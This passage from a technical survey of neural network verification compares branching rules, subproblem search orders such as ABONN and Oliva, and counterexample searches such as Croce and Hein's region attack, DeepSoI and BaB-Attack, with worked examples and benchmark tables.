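The width rule splits A, although B causes twice as much error. The example gives both neurons an output weight of +1, but the directional gap includes upper lines only when the coefficient is negative. With weights of −1, A scores 1.0 and B scores 2.0, so the directional gap rule splits B as intended.

The example is a good argument against the width rule but not against BaBSR. The largest gap anywhere in A's range is 1.8, and the largest in B's is 2.0, so with negative coefficients of equal size and no constant terms, BaBSR would also split B. BaBSR and DRG-BaB disagree if B's range is −3 to 3 instead. B's largest gap is then 1.5, so BaBSR splits A. At the candidate, the gap is 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, so DRG-BaB splits B.

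### How well DRG-BaB performs

The main comparison ran all three rules inside alpha-beta-CROWN on the same graphics processor. The numbers are averages per query.

| Benchmark | BaBSR branches | DRG-BaB branches | FSB branches | BaBSR time | DRG-BaB time | FSB time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.80 s | 7.07 s | 10.27 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.18 s | 30.90 s | 19.61 s |
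| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.66 s | 29.37 s | 26.11 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.53 s | 9.64 s | 8.40 s |

On average, DRG-BaB needed fewer branches than BaBSR on Deep and Base but more on Wide and ConvBig. A few hard queries dominate these averages. On Wide, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR for 93% of queries and had a lower median number of branches (4 compared with 5), but a small number of queries produced very large search trees that raised its average. These large trees are consistent with the objection that correcting one point may leave the rest of a subproblem unresolved, although the experiment does not show why those queries were hard.

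FSB needed the fewest branches on all four benchmarks and the least time on three. Computing the effect of a few splits therefore seems more reliable than measuring the error at one point. DRG-BaB's score takes much less computation, which helped on Deep, where most queries needed little or no branching. A verifier could use the directional gap to choose FSB's shortlist, but Li, Song and Li did not test this.

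Another experiment measured how much the candidate contributes. Scoring the gaps at the centre of the input box gave an average of 11 branches on Deep, compared with 8 at the candidate. On Wide, the centre gave 79,847 and the candidate 52,884. Using the upper line's constant term, which does not depend on any input, gave 11,385 on Deep and 96,097 on Wide. On Deep, most of the benefit comes from measuring the gap at some input, and the candidate is only slightly better than the centre. On Wide, choosing the candidate over the centre makes a larger difference.

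### Charon: a learned policy for splitting the input region

DRG-BaB takes its candidate from the relaxation because a failed attack returns no input that violates even the relaxed property. The attack's best input still shows where the real margin is low and where a proof will probably need tight bounds. In *Optimization and Abstraction*, Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) used this information in Charon, a verifier that splits the input region.

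Charon first runs PGD on the region. If the attack finds no violation, a learned policy uses the attack's best input, x*, to choose whether to bound the network's possible values with intervals or with zonotopes, a class of symmetric polytopes that can represent dependencies between neurons. The policy also chooses how many of these shapes to use at once, since more shapes give tighter bounds but take longer. If the resulting bound is inconclusive, the policy chooses where to cut the region, and Charon repeats the process on both parts.

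The policy uses four features:

- the distance from the centre of the region to x*
- the margin at x*
- the size of the network's gradient at x*
- the average side length of the region.

The method splits the input region along either its longest side or the input coordinate that most influences the correct label's score. The cut can pass through the region's centre, x*, or any point between them.

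The safe example network shows why the position of the cut matters. Suppose the attack's best input is x = 0.6, with a margin of 0.08. The linear bounds used above prove both parts safe after a cut at x = 0.6. After a cut at the centre, x = 0, they prove only the left part safe, and the right part keeps the root's bound of −0.72. But if the attack starts at x = 0 and ends at x = −1, its best input does not help locate the difficult region around 0.6.

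Anderson and colleagues trained the policy on only 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. They aimed to minimise total solving time, counting any query unsolved after 700 seconds as 1,400 seconds. They then applied the policy to image classifiers, which have far more inputs than ACAS Xu.

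The test set had 602 queries on seven MNIST and CIFAR networks, one of them convolutional. Each query allowed bright pixels to become brighter. On the 585 queries for the other six networks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, an earlier verifier that also splits the input region, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Charon found counterexamples for 123 queries, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal found none.

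The 123 counterexamples show the value of running an attack on each region, but they provide little evidence about whether the learned splits help. To test the splits, Anderson and colleagues compared Charon with ReluVal on queries where the property holds, and ReluVal solved 35% to 70% as many as Charon. The two tools also use different bounding methods, so the policy may not explain the whole difference. A clearer test would keep Charon's bounding methods and replace x* with the centre of the region.

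The basic algorithm might run forever, because PGD may never find an existing violation, however small the region becomes. To guarantee that it stops, Charon treats any input whose margin is at most a small positive tolerance as a counterexample. With a tolerance of 0.1, it could return x = 0.6 as a counterexample for the safe example network, although the property holds there.

### CLEVEREST: attacking a simplified network

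CEGAR can also simplify the network. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes how the verifier CEGAR-NN repeatedly merges neurons that affect the output in the same way. Suppose a margin is 1 − ReLU(x − 0.2) − ReLU(x − 0.4). Replacing the two ReLUs with 2 ReLU(x − 0.2) gives a smaller network whose margin is never higher, so if the smaller network is safe, the original is too. At x = 0.75, however, the smaller network has a margin of −0.1 and the original has a margin of 0.1, so this counterexample is spurious. CEGAR-NN would then undo merges until the simplified network no longer violates the property at that input.

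CEGAR-NN uses Marabou to check each simplified network, which can take many minutes. In *CLEVEREST*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observed that early simplifications are often so crude that an attack can find a violation almost immediately. Their tool, CLEVEREST-NN, therefore runs PGD on the simplified network first. If PGD finds a violation, the tool tests that input on the original network. If the input also violates the property there, the tool returns it as a real counterexample; otherwise, it uses the input to undo merges. It calls Marabou only when the attack fails.

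After each merge, CLEVEREST-NN also searches the smaller network for a violation of the property. If it finds one, it cancels the merge and stops simplifying. This avoids starting verification from a network that is too crude to prove the property.

Zhao and colleagues tested CLEVEREST-NN on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with a limit of three hours per query. On 90 queries about the clear-of-conflict advisory, it solved 62 and CEGAR-NN solved 41. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the attacks, because Marabou gave wrong answers on simplified networks in 28 of the CEGAR-NN runs. A mix of very large and very small weights in those networks caused the errors. With attacks only in the simplification step, CLEVEREST-NN avoided the errors and solved 55 queries. Adding attacks to the refinement loop as well raised the total to 62 and made the tool 1.64 times as fast on average on the queries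 that both versions solved.

CLEVEREST-NN saves time by calling Marabou less often. CEGAR-NN called it 2.24 times per query on average, and CLEVEREST-NN called it 1.00 times. This is the minimum, because all 90 properties hold and each proof needs at least one call. An attack on a simplified network took 0.26 seconds on average, compared with about 1,007 seconds for a call to Marabou.

CLEVEREST-NN solved 877 of 900 robustness queries, while the version with attacks only in the simplification step solved 860. On queries that both solved, the full version was about 30 times as fast. Almost none of these networks were robust, so PGD could usually find a real counterexample without calling Marabou. Attacking the original network before simplification might have achieved much of this speed-up, but the experiments did not test this.

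Zhao and colleagues compared their tool only with CEGAR-NN, the one publicly available verifier of this type at the time. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) presents another method for simplifying and refining networks that was 11.6 to 26.6 times as fast as CEGAR-NN. CLEVEREST's attacks could in principle speed up that method too, since they need only a simplified network and a way to refine it.

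## Exploring first the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample

After several splits, a verifier usually has many open subproblems. It must choose which one to work on next, and then which neuron to split there. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) divides these choices in branch and bound between a search strategy, which picks the subproblem, and a branching rule, which splits it. The paper notes that the search strategy could use earlier bounds.

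The simplest strategy handles subproblems in the order the verifier created them. Several newer methods start with those that seem most likely to contain a counterexample.

### Order on safe and violated queries

Suppose the bounds are inconclusive at levels 0 (the root) through 9 of a search tree. Level 10 then has 1,024 subproblems, and the whole tree has 2,047. If the query is safe and the verifier can close every subproblem at level 10, it computes 2,047 bounds regardless of the order in which it explores the subproblems.

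The order of exploration matters a great deal when exactly one subproblem at level 10 gives a counterexample. A breadth-first search, which finishes each level before it starts the next, computes about 1,536 bounds on average. A search that always follows the branch that leads to that subproblem computes only 21, one for the root and two at each of the ten levels below it.

The search does not have to be that accurate to save time. A depth-first search, which finishes one side of each split before starting the other, computes 21 + 2,026(1 − p) bounds on average if it picks the correct side first with probability p. That is 1,034 bounds for p = 0.5 and 426 for p = 0.8. If a random tenth of the level-10 subproblems give counterexamples, even an unguided depth-first search finds one after roughly 30 bounds, while breadth-first search still computes more than 1,000.

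Research on optimisation supports the claim about safe queries. *Optimization Bounds from the Branching Dual* (2019) proves that, with a fixed rule for choosing what to split, always expanding the subproblem with the worst bound gives the smallest tree that establishes a given bound. For a safe query, every order gives this tree, because the verifier has to split each subproblem whose bound is inconclusive and never splits the others. This assumes that the choice of which neuron to split depends only on the subproblem, not on what the verifier did elsewhere.

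The theorem does not show that the worst-bound rule finds counterexamples quickly, since the search on a violated query stops at the first counterexample. The rule also requires memory for all the open subproblems. *Disjunctive Branch-and-Bound for Certifiably Optimal Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2023) recommends the rule for a different optimisation problem, but switches to depth-first search when memory runs low.

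### Ordering the wrong labels

A verifier can apply the worst-bound rule before it splits any neuron. A robustness query contains one smaller query for each wrong label, as in targeted attacks. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) sorts these queries by how likely each is to be violated.

The verifier first computes a range for every label's score over the allowed inputs. The "affinity" of a wrong label is the top of its range minus the bottom of the correct label's range. If this is negative, the wrong label can never outscore the correct one, so the verifier skips it. It checks the remaining labels in decreasing order of affinity. In the paper's example, the correct label's score lies between 1 and 14, and the ranges for the three wrong labels are 4 to 24, −11 to 0, and −4 to 8. Their affinities are 23, −1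 and 7, so the verifier checks the first label, then the third, and skips the second. The negative of the affinity is a lower bound on the correct label's margin over the wrong one, so the label with the largest affinity has the worst bound.

The order of the list of labels depends on the radius. For one image of the digit 7, the list is empty at a pixel change of 3, which proves robustness immediately. The list begins with the label 3 at a pixel change of 5, and with the label 9 at a pixel change of 7.

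Guo and colleagues tested the method with four verifiers on eight MNIST networks and 100 images. Labels near the top of the list were usually violated more often than those further down. The largest speed-up, 218, came mostly from ruling out labels rather than ordering them. It occurred with DeepZ, an incomplete verifier, on a convolutional network where the sorting step ruled out so many labels that the total time fell from 2,362 seconds to under 11. Neurify already skipped impossible labels, so its gain came from the order alone and was at most 4.55, measured as the time saved divided by the new total time. Ordering helped less at large radii, where many labels have violations and almost any order finds one early.

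An earlier paper on the same idea, *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020), found that order can also help on safe queries if the verifier limits the number of refinements. Neurify stops at such a limit, and with sorted labels it proved some images robust that it had left undecided without sorting.

### A score for subproblems

Neuron splits produce far more subproblems than there are labels, and at many different depths. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, introduced a score for ranking them in a verifier called ABONN. A later verifier from an overlapping team, Oliva, uses the same score. For an open subproblem with a spurious candidate, it is

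score = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · bound/worst bound.

Depth is the number of neuron splits that led to the subproblem, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, normally 0.5. Both bounds are negative, so their ratio is positive. The score is −∞ for a subproblem that the verifier has proved safe and +∞ for one with a real counterexample.

The ABONN paper gives an example in which the root has a bound of −2.7 and its two children have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. Assume that the network has four ReLUs and that the root's bound is the worst. The scores are then

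0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 2.52/2.7 ≈ 0.59

0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 2.65/2.7 ≈ 0.62.

ABONN therefore splits the second child, and one of the two new subproblems gives a real counterexample. Breadth-first search splits the first child too, so it computes seven bounds where ABONN computes five.

A very negative bound may leave more room for a violation, which is the argument for the second term, or it may result from a loose relaxation. In the safe example network, the part with x ≥ 0.2 has a linear bound of −0.72 and no violations. In the unsafe one, the part with x ≤ 0.6 has a bound of only −0.12 but contains violations. If both were subproblems of one query, the second term would favour the one without violations.

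The depth term favours subproblems reached after more splits, where candidate counterexamples are more likely to be real. Without it, the search would tend to return to shallow subproblems, because bounds usually rise as the verifier splits. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded search trees from alpha-beta-CROWN on five networks. On each network, at least 96.6% of the steps from a subproblem to one of its children did not lower the bound.

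On networks of realistic size, though, the depth term is tiny. In a network with four ReLUs, each split adds 0.125 to the score. In the CIFAR-10 network Wide, which has 6,244 ReLUs, 40 splits together add about 0.003. A bound that is worse by 0.6% of the worst bound adds the same amount. At the usual weight, choosing subproblems by this score is therefore very close to choosing the one with the worst bound.

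### ABONN's tree search

A search that always follows the highest score can spend a long time in the wrong part of the tree. ABONN avoids this by using Monte Carlo tree search, which favours promising branches but regularly returns to neglected ones. Each round has three steps.

1. Starting at the root, move repeatedly to the child with the higher selection value, until reaching a subproblem that has not yet been split.
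2. Split it, bound both new subproblems, and run the real network on their candidates.
3. Give each subproblem on the path back to the root the higher score of its two children.

The selection value of a child is

R + c · √(2 ln N / n),

where R is the score passed up to that child, n is the number of subproblems in the child's part of the tree, and N is the number in its parent's part. The second term is larger for a child that ABONN has explored less. The constant c controls how much this counts, and the default is 0.2.

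In the example, both children start with n = 1 and N = 3, so each gets the same bonus of 0.30 and ABONN picks the child with the higher score. Suppose splitting the second child had produced no counterexample, and the best new bound had been −2.43. The subproblem with that bound would score 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, and N would now be 5. The second child, with n = 3, would have a selection value of 0.70 + 0.21 = 0.91. The first, still with n = 1, would have 0.59 + 0.36 = 0.95, so ABONN would try the first child next.

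ABONN remains complete because it never discards an open subproblem. A subproblem scores −∞ when both its children do, and if the root scores −∞, the property holds. A search meant only to find counterexamples can permanently drop unpromising subproblems, as beam search does.

### Oliva's greedy and annealing versions

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions of Oliva. The greedy version picks the child with the higher score at every step, so in the modified example it would stay with the second child.

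The other version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes many random moves at first and fewer later. Where two children have scores that differ by d, it computes

probability = e^(−d/T).

With this probability, the search picks one of the two children by a coin toss. Otherwise, it picks the one with the higher score. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. If one child is already proved safe, d is infinite, so the search always picks the other.

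The cooling is slow compared with the size of most searches. For the two scores in ABONN's example, d is 0.024. The search picks the lower-scoring child 49% of the time at the start, 31% after 300 rounds, and 1% after 500 rounds. Each round bounds two new subproblems, so 500 rounds produce 1,000. More than half of the breadth-first trees in Oliva's experiments had between 50 and 1,000 subproblems. When scores are this close, a typical run therefore chooses between children nearly at random for most of its length.

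One benefit of randomness is that a second run can find a counterexample that the first missed. Zhang and colleagues compared the randomised version of Oliva with ABONN on 34 violated queries. On many of the harder ones, ABONN found nothing within the time limit, while repeated runs of Oliva found a counterexample. The comparison favours Oliva, because several runs use more total time than one. In one case, they let ABONN continue past the limit, and it still found no counterexample.

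### How many queries each method solved

Both papers test local robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Their main baseline visits subproblems breadth-first but uses the same bounding method and rule for choosing neurons as the new tools, so the comparison isolates the effect of the order of visits well.

Fukuda and colleagues used 552 queries, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for the baseline. The table shows how many each tool solved.

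| Network | Queries | Breadth-first | alpha-beta-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, 4 × 256 | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |

ABONN solved 397 queries and the baseline solved 230. The whole advantage comes from CIFAR-10, since on the two MNIST networks ABONN solved slightly fewer queries than the baseline, 149 compared with 154. The solved counts are a better guide than the paper's CIFAR-10 speed-ups, because the abstract gives a maximum of 24.7 times while the text gives a range of around 20 to 80 times.

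For Oliva, Zhang and colleagues collected 690 queries. For each image, they adjusted the radius until the baseline had to split at least once.

| Network | Queries | Breadth-first | alpha-beta-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 × 256 | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
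| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |

The greedy version solved 539 queries, the annealing version 510 and the baseline 276. (The paper's text attributes the 99 solved queries on the smaller MNIST network to the greedy version, but its table attributes them to the annealing version.) On the larger MNIST network, the annealing version solved 12 fewer queries than the baseline, although the abstract says that changing the order will not reduce performance.

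The abstract also reports speed-ups of up to 80. In the table of speed-ups over the baseline, the greedy version has a maximum of 80.97 but a median of only 2.21, and the annealing version has a maximum of 75.13 and a median of 2.18. The greedy version's median is 6.93 on Base, just under 3 on Wide and Deep, and close to 1 on both MNIST networks. Its worst result is 0.02, meaning it took about 50 times as long as the baseline. The largest speed-ups occur on queries where the baseline ran for about 1,000 seconds, so the time limit affects how large they can be.

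### Results on violated and safe queries

If order helps only when a violation exists, the gains should come from violated queries. Oliva's results fit this well, with both versions clearly faster than the baseline on violated queries and about as fast on certified ones. The greedy version solved 271 queries that the baseline did not, so most of these are probably violated.

ABONN's results match this pattern less closely. On the smaller MNIST network, it was faster on violated queries and about the same on certified ones, but on Deep it was also faster on certified queries. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that their order leads the verifier to choose better neurons. But if the choice of neuron depends only on the subproblem, as their pseudocode indicates, the verifier builds the same tree for a safe query in any order. Either the implementation uses information from elsewhere in the search,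 or the time difference has another cause.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the score. Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 on a sample of 25 queries about Wide. The greedy version's average speed-up peaked at 4.69, when λ was 0.5, and never fell below 3.39. At λ = 1 the score ignores the bound, so the search continues with the deepest open subproblem. A plain depth-first search might therefore achieve much of the speed-up and would be a useful second baseline.

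### Hardware and easy violations

The comparison with alpha-beta-CROWN is weaker than the one with the breadth-first baseline. Both papers report using a machine with an eight-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory, and neither mentions a graphics processor. On eight processor cores, alpha-beta-CROWN loses most of the advantage of its parallel bounding, so the number of problems each tool solved does not show how alpha-beta-CROWN would compare on its usual hardware.

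A graphics processor can also make order matter less, because it bounds many subproblems at once. In the ten-level tree described earlier, no level has more than 1,024 subproblems. A verifier that can bound that many in one batch finishes the whole tree in 11 batches. A search that always picks the right side also needs 11 steps, because each level depends on the one above. Order matters again when the open subproblems no longer fit in one batch. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes first-in, first-out selection as one simple way to build a complete verifier, and selection in batches as an improvement. The breadth-first baseline is therefore a fair control for testing order, but it does not represent current practice.

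A larger gap in the evidence is that neither paper reports how many of the violated queries a standard PGD attack would have settled first. Zhang and colleagues removed queries that the baseline settled without splitting, but at that stage the baseline tests only the one candidate counterexample from its relaxation. PGD might have taken only seconds to find some of the counterexamples that ABONN and Oliva found after many splits.

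A better order should be credited only with finding violations that the usual initial attack misses. Greedy Oliva solved 271 extra queries, but the published numbers don't show how many of these PGD could have settled. The order could account for all 271, which would be very impressive, or for only about 27 if PGD could have settled 90% of them.

The comparison with NeuralSAT provides some indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran NeuralSAT with a random attack meant to catch easy violations, and the greedy version of Oliva still solved 226 queries that NeuralSAT did not. But the paper does not report how many violations the attack found, and an attack without gradients would be weak on images with thousands of input values. A better test would run PGD with its usual budget on every query and compare search orders only on those where PGD finds no violation.

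### Later tests

Ren and colleagues compared Oliva with alpha-beta-CROWN again in 2026, on 500 queries about the same kinds of networks. They also used an eight-core machine and a limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Tool | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |

Oliva found over six times as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN, which supports the claim that its order helps on violated queries. But it proved 80 fewer queries safe and solved fewer overall, whereas Oliva's own paper reported that it solved more. The mix of queries probably explains much of this reversal, since a set with more violated queries favours Oliva. The difference in proofs probably comes from the tools' bounding methods rather than the order in which they explore subproblems.

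Oliva found at least 37 violations that alpha-beta-CROWN missed. Ren and colleagues do not say whether alpha-beta-CROWN's usual PGD attack was switched on. If it was, the attack missed those violations too, which would be the best evidence so far that ordering subproblems finds counterexamples an initial attack misses.

ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, draws on Eager Falsification, ABONN and Oliva for its search. In the 2026 competition, where it could use a graphics processor, it came tenth of 13 tools, and alpha-beta-CROWN came first. Ladner and colleagues list ACT as entering 14 benchmarks and alpha-beta-CROWN as entering every benchmark. The final score adds up the results from all benchmarks, so ACT's place partly reflects those it did not enter and does not isolate the effect of search order. Both later tests also involve researchers who worked on Oliva, so an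 independent comparison would be useful.

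## Searching activation patterns for counterexamples that gradient attacks miss

The search orders in the previous section help a verifier reach a counterexample while it is still building a proof. An attack can search the same activation patterns without attempting a proof. This search takes much longer than PGD, so it is mainly useful on hard instances, which neither strong attacks nor verifiers can settle.

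### From inputs to patterns

As in Sherlock's local search, a linear program can find the lowest margin among all inputs that share an activation pattern. The attack then only has to choose which patterns to try. Any input provides a starting pattern, because running the network on it shows which ReLUs are on.

In the unsafe example network, the input x = 0 turns on ReLU(x + 1) and leaves the other two off. The linear program for this pattern returns x = −1, where PGD also gets stuck, with a margin of 0.2. Switching ReLU(x − 0.2) on gives the pattern for inputs between 0.2 and 0.6. The linear program for that pattern returns a counterexample, x = 0.6, with a margin of −0.12. PGD would have to climb the peak between these two points, whereas a search over patterns gets from one to the other by switching a single ReLU.

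Masked gradients are also less of a problem. In the earlier example, g(x) = 0.2 − ReLU(x − 0.5), most PGD runs never leave their starting point, but fixing the ReLU as active and solving the linear program gives x = 1, with a margin of −0.3.

However, there are usually far too many patterns to try them all, and many are empty. In the example, no input turns ReLU(x − 0.6) on while ReLU(x − 0.2) is off. Solving a linear program also takes much longer than a gradient step. The methods below therefore differ mainly in how they choose the next pattern.

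### The integer-programming attack

The most direct method uses an integer-programming solver to choose the activation pattern. Like Sherlock's global search, it gives each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1, but it uses each neuron's own bounds in place of Sherlock's single large constant. If these variables can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints are exactly the triangle relaxation, so narrower ranges for the neurons' inputs give the solver better lower bounds.

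With enough time, the solver finds the lowest margin over all patterns, so no attack can do better. In their paper on BaB-Attack, Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why the solver is slow in practice. A general-purpose solver does not exploit the structure of the neural network, cannot use the results of gradient attacks, and runs mostly on the CPU.

### Croce and Hein's attack on linear regions

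Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, look for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. If the change is within the query's radius, the changed image is a counterexample. Inputs that share an activation pattern form a linear region. Within one region, finding the smallest change that makes a given wrong label win or tie is a convex problem that a standard solver can solve exactly.

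Croce and Hein choose regions at random instead of moving from each solution to a neighbouring region. The solution usually lies where several ReLUs switch at once, and the number of regions that meet there can grow exponentially with the number of those ReLUs. Their attack starts from an adversarial image found by a fast gradient attack, samples points near the best images so far, and solves the convex problem in each point's region. To avoid concentrating on one area, it keeps ten adversarial images and also searches around those up to 1.5 times as far from the original as the best one. With the published settings, it checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

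On two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 ReLUs, the attack found the smallest possible change for all 50 test images, a result verified with integer programming. It took about two seconds or less per image, while the integer-programming implementation took over 1,000 seconds. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient method, found changes that were 3% to 7% larger than necessary on average and 45% larger in the worst case.

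Random points land in large regions more often than in small ones. Favoring large regions is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it makes the attack less suited to finding very narrow violations, such as the ones Zhou and colleagues planted.

In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) adapted the method to run on graphics processors and applied it to networks with up to 2.8 million neurons. The new version records the activation patterns it has visited so that it doesn't search them again. They tested an MNIST network that had been trained to resist limited changes to each pixel, but they limited the Euclidean distance of the change to 2 instead. The estimate from PGD with 10,000 restarts was that the network was robust on 53.6% of images. The region attack reduced this to 3.2%.

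The region attack's advantage over PGD depends on the network. On another MNIST network, trained to resist changes measured by Euclidean distance, PGD was the stronger attack at a distance of 2.5. It found no counterexample for 36.6% of images, compared with 41.6% for the region attack.

The method in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Cai and Serra, 2024) resembles Sherlock's local search, but it enters the next region by taking a small step in the direction it was already moving instead of making a random change. In a test on 50 MNIST images with an hour for each, it found an adversarial image in 10% of cases where the integer-programming solver Gurobi had found none.

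### Marabou's sum of infeasibilities

*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) introduces DeepSoI, a method in the verifier Marabou that starts from a solution of the relaxation and tries to turn it into a real counterexample. A region attack, by contrast, always works with inputs that the real network can process. DeepSoI adds to the triangle relaxation the condition that the margin is zero or negative, so every solution violates the property, but some ReLU outputs may be wrong for their inputs.

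For a ReLU with input z and output r, the error is

min(r, r − z).

The first value is the error if the ReLU should be off, and the second is the error if it should be on. Neither can be negative within the triangle. The sum of infeasibilities adds up the smaller of the two errors for every ReLU. It is zero exactly when the solution describes a real run of the network, and the input is then a counterexample.

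A linear program cannot minimise this sum directly because of the minimum in each term. DeepSoI therefore chooses one of the two values for each ReLU, which gives a linear cost, and minimises that. It then picks a ReLU at random, switches it to the other value, and solves again. It accepts the switch if the cost does not rise. If the cost rises by Δ, it accepts with probability e^(−10Δ), which lets the search escape a local minimum.

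On the unsafe example network, suppose the relaxation's first solution is at x = 0, where both unstable ReLUs are off. The lowest cost for this activation pattern is about 0.143, at x = −0.64, so the solution does not match the network's actual behavior. Switching ReLU(x − 0.6) to "on" raises the lowest cost to 0.4, and DeepSoI accepts this switch with about 8% probability. Switching ReLU(x − 0.2) instead lowers the cost to zero. Every zero-cost solution then has x between 0.54 and 0.6, where the network's real margin is zero or negative.

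DeepSoI cannot realistically prove a property on its own, since it would have to try every activation pattern. Marabou therefore runs it on each subproblem of a branch and bound search and splits the subproblem after DeepSoI rejects two switches. It gives priority to splitting ReLUs whose switches have changed the objective most.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 990 queries about 11 networks, giving each query one hour and one processor thread. Without DeepSoI, Marabou solved 463 queries. Adding DeepSoI raised the total to 711, and the new splitting rule raised it to 730. An integer-programming attack on the same queries solved 673. A version of Marabou that ran two splitting rules in parallel gained over ERAN, another CPU-based verifier, mainly on violated queries.

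The team also tested whether a standard attack would have found the same violations. For 40 images on each of three MNIST networks, they took the smallest adversarial change found by AutoAttack, a collection of attacks, and used Marabou to search for a smaller one. Marabou found one in 53.3% of the 120 cases and reduced the change by 26.3% on average. It had up to 30 minutes per case, so part of this gain may come from the extra time.

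### BaB-Attack and its pool of near-misses

BaB-Attack combines gradient attacks, bounds from alpha-beta-CROWN and integer programming. It depends on a pool of near-misses, which are allowed inputs whose margin is positive but close to zero. A version of PGD with diversified starting points fills the pool before the search begins. The pool holds only the inputs with the lowest margins, each with a different activation pattern.

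Two searches then run in parallel and share the pool.

- The top-down search starts with no ReLUs fixed and fixes more of them at each step. It runs mainly on a graphics processor.
- The bottom-up search starts from the complete pattern of a near-miss and frees some of its ReLUs. It runs on the CPU.

Both searches eventually pass smaller integer programs to Gurobi. If Gurobi finds an input with a negative margin, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, its best solutions go into the pool if they are good enough, as do inputs that alpha-beta-CROWN finds while bounding subproblems.

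### The beam search

The top-down search is a beam search, which keeps a limited number of subproblems at each stage and drops the others. In each round, it takes every subproblem it has kept and splits eight ReLUs in all possible ways, which gives 2⁸ = 256 new subproblems. Alpha-beta-CROWN computes lower bounds for all of them in one batch. The attack discards those with positive bounds and chooses which of the others to keep at random, with probabilities

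pᵢ = e^(−T·Lᵢ) / (sum of e^(−T·Lⱼ) over all subproblems j with Lⱼ < 0),

where Lᵢ is the lower bound of subproblem i and T is 0.1. Suppose four subproblems have bounds of −10, −5, −1 and 0.5. The last is safe. The weights of the others are e¹ = 2.72, e^0.5 = 1.65 and e^0.1 = 1.11, so the first choice falls on them with probabilities of about 50%, 30% and 20%. The attack then chooses again from those that remain until it has enough.

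In each round, the attack keeps a number of subproblems equal to the batch size divided by 256. If the processor can bound 4,096 subproblems at once, the attack keeps 16, and after five rounds it has fixed 40 ReLUs in each remaining subproblem. A verifier that always splits the subproblem with the worst bound would spread the same work over a wider and shallower tree.

With T = 0.1, the bounds have little influence when they are close together. A bound of −2 gets about 11% more weight than a bound of −1. This keeps the search varied in case some of the bounds are loose.

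The beam search does not have to fix every ReLU, because after each round BaB-Attack can pass some of the subproblems to Gurobi as integer programs. Gurobi then searches the remaining activation patterns in each subproblem, with a time limit of 30 seconds to 6 minutes per program, depending on the network.

Zhang and colleagues note that a beam search could be complete if it returned to the subproblems it had dropped. BaB-Attack does not return to them, so its failure to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

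### Fixing and freeing activations

Most ReLUs may still be undecided even after several rounds of beam search. BaB-Attack uses its pool of near-misses to fix more of them at once, a technique called diving. If nearly all the near-misses have a certain ReLU on, a real counterexample probably does too.

Suppose a network has six unstable ReLUs and the pool contains five near-misses, where 1 means on and 0 means off:

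| Near-miss | Margin | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | ReLU 3 | ReLU 4 | ReLU 5 | ReLU 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.03 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.06 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement | | 100% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 100% |

Diving fixes every ReLU whose agreement reaches a threshold C. With C = 100%, it fixes ReLUs 1 and 6 on and ReLU 2 off, which reduces the 64 possible patterns to eight. If the beam search has already fixed ReLU 3 off, four patterns remain. With C = 80%, diving also fixes ReLU 4 on, leaving two.

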